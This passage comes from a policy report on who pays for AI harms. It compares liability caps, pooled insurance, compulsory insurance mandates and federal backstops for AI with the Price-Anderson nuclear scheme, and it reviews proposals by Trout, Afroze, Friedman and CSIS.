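Victims might wait a long time for money from the second layer, because operators don't have to contribute more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. At that rate, the pool would take more than six years to pay out in full.

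No American nuclear accident has reached the second layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Families who had left the area received money sooner than most victims of other industrial accidents do. Insurers advanced their living expenses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

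The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

### Why a cap or backstop can be a subsidy

Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. With liability capped at $16.3 billion, the industry pays for only $163,000 of that. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $837,000, which amounts to free insurance for the reactor. Its electricity then looks cheaper than it is, and companies may build more reactors than they would if they paid the whole cost.

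Pooling weakens each owner's reason to be careful but gives all of them a reason to watch each other. In the $20 billion accident, the owner of a single reactor would pay only $166 million of the second layer, and its competitors would pay the rest. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute that inspects its members' plants.

A government backstop, in which the state pays losses above a certain level, is a subsidy if the state charges nothing for it. A flat fee can cover the cost, but a company pays the same fee even if it makes its system safer. Trout criticises Price-Anderson and the US terrorism insurance programme for charging essentially flat rates, and cites evidence that the terrorism programme has made insurers less careful.

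The best defence of these schemes is that governments usually end up paying for disasters anyway, and an explicit backstop can at least require companies to contribute first. Trout credits both programmes with getting private insurers to cover more of the risk, and notes that the United States gradually replaced much of its original nuclear guarantee with payments by the industry.

A cap on what AI firms pay for harm could easily favour autonomous firms. Suppose most of the expected harm in the earlier example came from rare catastrophes, and the cap left firms paying for only 16 percent of the total. An autonomous job would then cost the firm about $71 and a human-directed job about $102, even though the human-directed job would be $15 cheaper if all the harm were counted.

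### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout thinks governments should require a few leading developers to carry insurance, but only for specific catastrophes, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more. Like the punitive damages Weil proposes, the premiums would make developers pay for a disaster before it happened.

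Nobody sells such a policy today. Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, and that insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry share the risk if the developers did not.

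Trout would not let developers use a captive insurer, because it would do little to restrain the developer that owns it. Members of a mutual insurer would pay for each other's accidents and could lend it engineers who understand the technology. Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the compulsory first layer of nuclear cover, as an example of a specialised insurer that inspects its customers and adjusts their premiums based on what it finds.

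A single insurer might resist better safety standards because, under a negligence rule, a higher standard makes all its customers easier to sue. Trout therefore thinks the mandate would work better with strict liability.

Trout compares this narrow mandate with a broad one that would require many developers and deployers to carry perhaps $100 million in coverage for all sorts of AI accidents. He expects the broad mandate to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, wait for claims instead of studying the risks, and spread their attention over too many customers. That is a good argument if the aim is to prevent disasters, but the narrow mandate wouldn't reach the rent collector with $50,000, or any other thinly capitalized deployer that undercuts firms with human staff. A broad mandate would reach those firms if the government could find them.

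Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, proposes something between the two. Both sellers and users of AI would have to join a mutual fund for their industry once they passed a threshold, such as 10,000 hiring decisions a year made with AI. The funds would be modelled on the clubs through which shipowners have insured each other since 1855. Victims would claim from the fund without proving fault, and members with human oversight and regular audits would pay less.

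That discount would give human-directed firms a direct advantage over autonomous ones. But a company that made 50,000 hiring decisions a year could avoid the threshold by dividing itself into six, much as Carlton divided his taxis, so the law would have to count companies under common ownership together.

### Making other developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the leading developers jointly cover damage beyond what the responsible developer can pay, much like the second layer of Price-Anderson. If one developer caused $100 billion of damage and could pay only $40 billion, the others would owe the remaining $60 billion. They would therefore have a strong reason to object if a competitor tested dangerous agents without proper monitoring.

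The plan would cover large developers but not small deployers or ownerless agents, and a developer could try to avoid it by moving abroad or staying just below the legal definition of a leading firm. It also works only if the other developers stay rich enough to pay. After a reactor accident, other nuclear plants can usually go on selling electricity, but an AI catastrophe might frighten customers and investors away from every developer just when payment was due.

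A legislature could extend the idea by making developers pay damages when a deployer using their model cannot. Developers would then probably require proof of insurance from their customers, as banks and landlords do, which would help protect strangers who are in no position to require it themselves. Shell companies could avoid the requirement by running freely available models on their own hardware.

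### CSIS's staged backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes but introduce it in stages. Its outline comes from a report led by Trout's employer and follows Price-Anderson. Private insurance would pay the first $500 million or so, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the federal government would cover losses beyond that. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents first, because nobody can yet say how large each layer should be.

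Congress would also have to define exactly which events count. CSIS cites as a warning the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over a 2017 cyberattack. The two sides fought for years over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and settled the day before a hearing in New Jersey's Supreme Court.

The nuclear comparison has limits, which CSIS acknowledges. The United States has fewer than a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that have nothing else in common. It is also less clear who should bear liability as the reactor owner does. Channelling all liability to developers would be simpler for victims, but it would remove liability from the deployers, who decide whether a person approves what an agent does.

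CSIS wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI, so a successful backstop would probably make autonomous operation easier to finance. It could also make autonomous operation too cheap, depending on how much developers and deployers paid for the backstop. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the problem is serious enough to need a special solution. They expect an AI insurance market to develop as cyber insurance did.

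### Where insurance is already compulsory

No jurisdiction appears to have a general requirement that businesses insure their AI agents. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission left it out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022 and later withdrew. In March 2026 China issued guidelines that encourage insurers to cover AI, to speed up its use. From July 2027 the US state of Connecticut will license private organisations to check AI systems, but companies can choose whether to take part.

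Existing financial requirements mostly cover machines that can hit people. California requires companies with driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. Florida requires the operator of a pavement delivery robot to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. A company in either state can give an AI agent control of its customers' bank accounts without liability insurance, unless a rule for its trade or a cautious customer requires it.
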